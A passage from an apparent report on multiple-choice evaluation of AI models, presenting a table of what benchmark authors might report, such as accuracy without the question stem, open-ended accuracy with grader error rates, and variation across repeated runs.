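Since no repair blocks every use of the options, a reader needs more than one number to interpret a score. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting a model's reasoning and its selection of an option separately. The judicial exam study recommends publishing each model's score without the question, corrected for position habits. Together with the other trials, their advice suggests a fairly short list:

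| What to report | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the options, how many there were, and whether the model could reason after seeing them | How much blind guessing could add, and whether the model had a chance to compare or test the options |
| Open-ended accuracy on the same questions, with the grader's name and its error rate on a sample checked by hand | The exploitation gap, and how much of it could be grading error |
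| Accuracy without the stem, and without any image, corrected for position habits | How much the options give away to this particular model |
| How many questions the designers dropped, why, and which model they used as a filter | Whether the remaining questions favour some models or subjects |
| For "none of the above", how often it was right and how often the model chose it | Whether the model chooses it too readily or too rarely |
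| Results from repeated runs | How much the scores vary by chance |
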